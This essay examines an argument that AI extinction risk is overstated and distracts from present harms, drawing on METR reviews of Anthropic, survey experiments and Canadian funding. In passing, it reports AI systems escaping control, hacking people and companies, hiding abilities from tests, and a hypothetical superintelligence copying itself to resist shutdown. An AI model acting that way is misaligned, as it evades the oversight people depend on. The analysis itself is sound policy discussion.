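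Most of these measures would come after superintelligence exists, and Swoboda and his co-authors don't think they would work. A superintelligence would expect people to try to shut it down. It could make copies of itself, or become so entangled with power grids and financial networks that turning it off would cause chaos. Swoboda and his co-authors find it more promising to stop before building one. But people would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to build it.

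Richards and his coauthors could answer that people don't have to succeed every time. If, for illustration, people had a 10% chance of failing at each of five checkpoints and the failures were independent, the chance of failing at all five would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But the failures may have the same cause. A government that ignores one warning because it is in an arms race will probably ignore the next one too, and an AI that can hide its abilities from one test may be able to hide them from others. In the extreme case where people either pass every checkpoint or fail every checkpoint, the chance of failing at all five is 10%, and the extra checkpoints add no protection.

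Gradual progress is a better reason for optimism. If weaker AI systems misbehave first, people can learn from them before the stakes become too high. Richards and colleagues write confidently that we will know in advance when extinction is becoming a more credible threat. AI companies have begun to publish estimates of how dangerous their models are, which provide some evidence to check that claim against.

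In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the estimate that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

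The first half of this verdict gives the essay some support, since AI systems in mid-2026 were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The second half counts against the essay, because if the risk is low only because capabilities are limited, it may rise as models improve, and the people measuring it might not notice.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), models may realize more often than the company believes that they are being tested, and dangerous capabilities could change suddenly with scale. More mundane mistakes are also possible. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that is part of its safeguards concerning chemical and biological weapons.

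The automation of AI research, which could lead to rapid self-improvement, is another natural checkpoint, and Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July. METR had seen extensive private data, but it was still unclear whether AI had passed the checkpoint.

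Outsiders have even less evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help its competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

### Whether people would act in time

Some people did act on the warnings of 2026. After the incidents that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A number of researchers and industry leaders also came to think that the whole field should slow down soon. In 2023, by contrast, no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. In September 2026,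 METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI. His written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), covers the OpenAI attack on the AI company Hugging Face. These responses are roughly what the essay predicted would follow a red flag.

The response was slow and incomplete. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that OpenAI didn't disclose the problem until the end of July, more than two months after the first escapes, and that the public learned only in August how serious it was. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cases of its AI hacking people were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. Companies have a strong incentive to interpret a warning as an ordinary bug, and Cotra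 says there is no settled method for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control.

Competition makes it even harder. Calvin also complains that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance that its models are safe. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can do more to raise the industry's standards if it stays at the frontier. That argument gives Anthropic a reason not to stop while its competitors continue.

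OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down only after their AI systems had acted outside their permitted limits. That delay was tolerable because the systems could do only limited damage. With an AI that could kill everyone, people would have to intervene before the first serious incident, and they would have to persuade companies whose models had not yet caused any problems to slow down.

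## Whether extinction risk should be a priority

Richards and colleagues disagree with the view that even a small chance of extinction might deserve a lot of attention, given what is at stake. In the later part of their essay, they argue that making extinction from AI a global priority would take attention, laws and money away from harms that AI is already causing. Many other critics, including the editors of *Nature*, have made a similar argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument.

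### Why the essay expects a distraction

The essay argues that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study every danger at once, and funders have to choose. Public attention is limited too, and people copy each other in deciding what to worry about, so debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Richards and colleagues conclude that a campaign about extinction would leave less attention and fewer resources for AI's effects on workers, privacy and cybersecurity, and for biased decisions and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments. It could also crowd out climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

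They give two examples from AI policy. Restricting the open release of AI models might help keep an AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market. Researchers who have to fill in questionnaires about existential risk may spend less time checking whether their results are reproducible or their models are biased. The conflict over open release is real, because a company can't both publish a model and withhold it. The questionnaire is a weaker example, since it could also include questions about bias.

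The essay adds that prioritizing extinction may get in the way of fixing known problems, but that "the converse is not true". Finite attention alone doesn't justify this asymmetry, since a researcher who spends a career on biased hiring software isn't spending it on superintelligence. The claim also depends on work on present harms protecting against extinction, and the essay ends with the hope that it does.

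Some work serves both purposes. Richards and colleagues want researchers to keep studying how to give AI systems a sense of ethics and how to detect manipulative behavior that no engineer intended. Other work overlaps less. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing biased and toxic text from training data, which is useful now but might do nothing about a far more capable AI with a harmful goal. They also discuss the broader idea that curbing ordinary human failings, such as recklessness, would deal with the extreme risks. But researchers may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

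Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop, and they concede that talk of rogue AI at least gets policymakers interested in safety. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Richards said the subject should occupy no more than a "small niche slice of research". So the disagreement is about how much to spend on this research, and the right amount depends partly on how likely extinction is.

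### Pascal's wager

The essay compares the case for prioritizing extinction risk to an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. Pascal held that it is rational to believe in God even if God may not exist, because the consequences of being wrong could be so severe. In the essay's version, the punishment for not believing is eternal damnation, which is infinitely bad.

One can compare risks by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its harm. If the harm is infinite, the result is infinite for any probability above zero. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance then rank as equally urgent, and both outrank every problem with finite harm. Richards and colleagues are right that nobody should set priorities this way.

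But the case for worrying about AI doesn't need an infinite cost. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and with a finite number the probability matters a great deal:

- At 10%, the expected toll is 8 billion × 0.1, or 800 million deaths.
- At 0.01%, it is 8 billion × 0.0001, or 800,000 deaths.
- At one in a billion, it is 8 deaths.

If the chance of AI causing human extinction were 10%, the risk would outrank almost any other problem. At 0.01%, the expected death toll would be somewhat higher than malaria's in a year. At one in a billion, it would be about that of a bad road accident, and the essay's advice would be sound.

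Counting people who would otherwise be born raises all of these figures. If extinction prevented a thousand times as many lives as there are people now, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would amount to 8,000 lives lost in expectation. Someone who expects a large enough future population can make even tiny probabilities dominate the calculation, and the comparison with Pascal is fair for that kind of argument. The arithmetic also measures only the size of the problem. A program that removed a hundredth of a 0.01% risk would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but nobody knows how much it would cost.

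The essay calls extinction extremely unlikely but gives no number. In a 2022 reply to Richards's interview, Byrnes imagined telling Richards that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within twenty years, and Richards answering that the real chance was one in a gazillion. Byrnes called this difference the crux of their disagreement and said that the misuse of less capable AI had no bearing on it. The 10% was only an example, and his own best guess was much higher.

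Richards and colleagues suspect that most AI researchers privately agree with them, since few want governments to bomb data centers or to control AI as tightly as nuclear weapons. But a researcher might take the risk seriously and still oppose bombing data centers, thinking it would start a war or fail. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a survey of machine learning researchers whose median estimate for the chance of an outcome such as human extinction was 5%. If that outcome were always extinction, a 5% chance would mean 400 million expected deaths. Such figures are guesses, but they don't suggest that researchers dismiss the risk of extinction as they might dismiss the risk of hell.

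### The comparison with asteroids

A large asteroid could also kill everyone, and the essay points out that people invest relatively little in preventing this because an impact is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. The investment is small compared with what the world spends on clean energy, but NASA's planetary defense program has lately cost in the low hundreds of millions of US dollars a year. Ten months before the essay came out, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether this would change its orbit. The mission, called DART, cost roughly US$325 million and succeeded in changing the orbit.

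An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens perhaps once in 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. If spending should be proportional to probability, and US$200 million a year is right for asteroids, then a 0.01% chance of extinction from AI this century would justify US$20 billion a year, because it is a hundred times higher. A one-in-a-billion chance would justify US$200,000 a year.

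This comparison is crude. Much of the asteroid money goes toward finding smaller rocks that could destroy a city, which arrive far more often. Astronomers can also calculate orbits, while no one has a comparable method for AI. Still, astronomers are confident that no very large asteroid is about to hit the Earth partly because governments paid them to look. The example supports paying people to find out how dangerous AI is, even if they conclude that the danger is small.

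### Whether one worry drives out another

Richards had already made the distraction argument more briefly on Twitter, and Byrnes had another objection to it. He argued that AI misuse and a superintelligence escaping control are separate problems, and that either or both could be real. The existence of AI misuse doesn't show that superintelligence is safe, any more than the existence of heart disease does. People could make the same complaint about any cause, because there is always something else to worry about.

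This argument works against anyone who treats present harms as evidence that extinction won't happen. It works less well against the essay, which argues separately that extinction is unlikely and uses the concern about distraction only to argue about priorities. Byrnes accepted that priorities involve tradeoffs, since money donated to one cause can't go to another. But he thought the two AI problems would often get worse together. For example, it is hard to inspect what happens inside large models, which makes both social media algorithms and a future superintelligence harder to control.

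Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of this distraction and found few. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown. They concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, but granted that there may be some tradeoffs.

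Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the rebuttal, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Much of the rebuttal also addresses a different version of the argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype and lets technology executives dominate the debate. The essay's version assumes only that attention is limited. The California bills don't show how many more laws on present harms would have passed if nobody had been talking about extinction.

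### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group that read none, each participant read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

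Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The main effects of the extinction headlines are listed below. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
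|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and didn't consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only the second study gives the distraction argument any support, because people in it who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, that result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and it didn't appear again in the larger third study. The third study's uncorrected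 P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, though a small one is possible.

In the third study, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to care about AI, report that messages about extinction haven't led to sustained mobilization, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If extinction warnings have little effect on the public, they probably don't distract it much from immediate harms either.

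But these experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they don't show what months of coverage would do. Participants can also rate both kinds of harm highly, while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Richards and colleagues were worried about regulators, researchers and funders at least as much as about the public, so the evidence has to include budgets and laws.

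### Where Canada's money has gone

Canada is a convenient test because CIFAR runs both the chairs and a research program on AI safety. The government promised $50 million for AI safety in April 2024 and launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute that November. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) reports that CIFAR got $27 million for the institute's research program.

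The program did not put extinction first. Its directors said that it would initially focus on current and emerging risks rather than on the longer-term threat to humanity's survival, as reported in Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The grants since then fit that description:

| Announced | Projects | Amount | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | $1 million | Misinformation, privacy, self-driving laboratories, oversight of AI agents |
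| November 2025 | 2 | $1.4 million | Bias against dialects, AI-generated evidence in court |
| February 2026 | 4 | $660,000 for the first year | Alignment |
| March 2026 | 8 | Over $1 million | Misinformation, political persuasion, Indigenous governance, certification |

*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists the first ten projects, and *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* (Academica) covers the two larger networks. These projects and networks account for the $2.4 million the program awarded in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). The alignment grants, described in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), are Canada's contribution to a UK-led international project. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists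 the eight most recent projects.

Together, the grants cover 24 projects and total a little over $4 million. The February 2026 grants are about 16% of the money. Adding three June 2025 projects on aligning or restraining AI agents brings the share to about a quarter, though even these are mostly about making existing kinds of AI work as intended. This share is probably within Richards's small niche slice.

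The debate about extreme risks even seems to have helped fund research on ordinary ones. Canada's $50 million was part of its commitment to the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a 2023 summit in Britain that emphasized existential risk. Some of the money has since paid for work on dialect bias and fake evidence, though Canada might have funded research on these subjects without the summit.

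All of this is much less than the nearly $250 million the government has budgeted for the chairs since 2017. The May 2026 round of chairs alone cost ten times what the safety program awarded in its first year. The two budgets overlap in practice, though, because chairholders lead three of the four alignment projects.

The federal strategy of June 2026 added $50 million for the institute, about 2% of the strategy's $2.3 billion. The Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences, in *Federation's response to Canada's new National AI Strategy*, says this money is for technical research, tracking emerging risks and evaluating AI models. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, lists $700 million for access to computing power, $500 million for regional AI programs and $500 million for a fund to invest in technology companies. If work on bias and privacy is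 short of money in Canada, the promotion of AI has taken far more from it than fear of extinction has.

A bill to regulate AI in Canada, introduced in 2022, died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises privacy legislation but gives few details. It notes that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but it mainly aims to get more Canadians to use AI. Its target is to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

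Official attention has begun to shift toward extreme risks. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The partnership covers the risks and capabilities of the most advanced models, but the announcement has no budget figures. The next rounds of grants will be a better test of the essay's prediction, because officials now have more reason to favor extreme risks over present harms.

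The chairholders include people on both sides. Bengio is one of them, and he also received one of the first safety grants, for a system to monitor AI agents. Davidson lists both Richards's co-author Sridhar and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto among the chairholders renewed in May 2026. Duvenaud co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how people could permanently lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover. In 2023 *The Economist* published an article by Richards next to one by Bengio, and Richards told Krohn on the podcast that their actual differences were relatively small.

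### Audits and regulation

Richards also told Krohn that he would prefer outside auditors to examine AI models before companies release them. He suggested borrowing from finance, where companies pay agencies such as Moody's to rate them because a good rating attracts customers. An AI company could likewise pay for a certificate that its model won't leak private data or tell a child to commit suicide. He wanted to try voluntary audits first because he thought strict rules like Europe's might hold back a young industry.

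He made exceptions where people could get hurt. For self-driving cars, he wanted either compulsory audits or laws that make companies liable if they skip an audit. He favored heavy regulation of anything potentially lethal, and pointed out that a drug company can't simply hire an auditor to approve a new medicine.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, and Richards acknowledged that some people would criticize the idea. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage investments the banks were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to investments that later collapsed. Outsiders may also never see an auditor's best evidence, as with the redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

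Voluntary audits are nevertheless becoming normal. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Richards's employer Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Richards proposed something similar in 2023, although much of the demand for audits came from concern about extreme risks.

Richards's exceptions could lead to much stricter rules than he had in mind. A general-purpose model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, or break into a hospital's computers on its own, belongs in the same category as medicines, not with chatbots that need a seal of approval. He drew this distinction in 2023, before AI agents had hacked other companies, and may now consider more systems dangerous.
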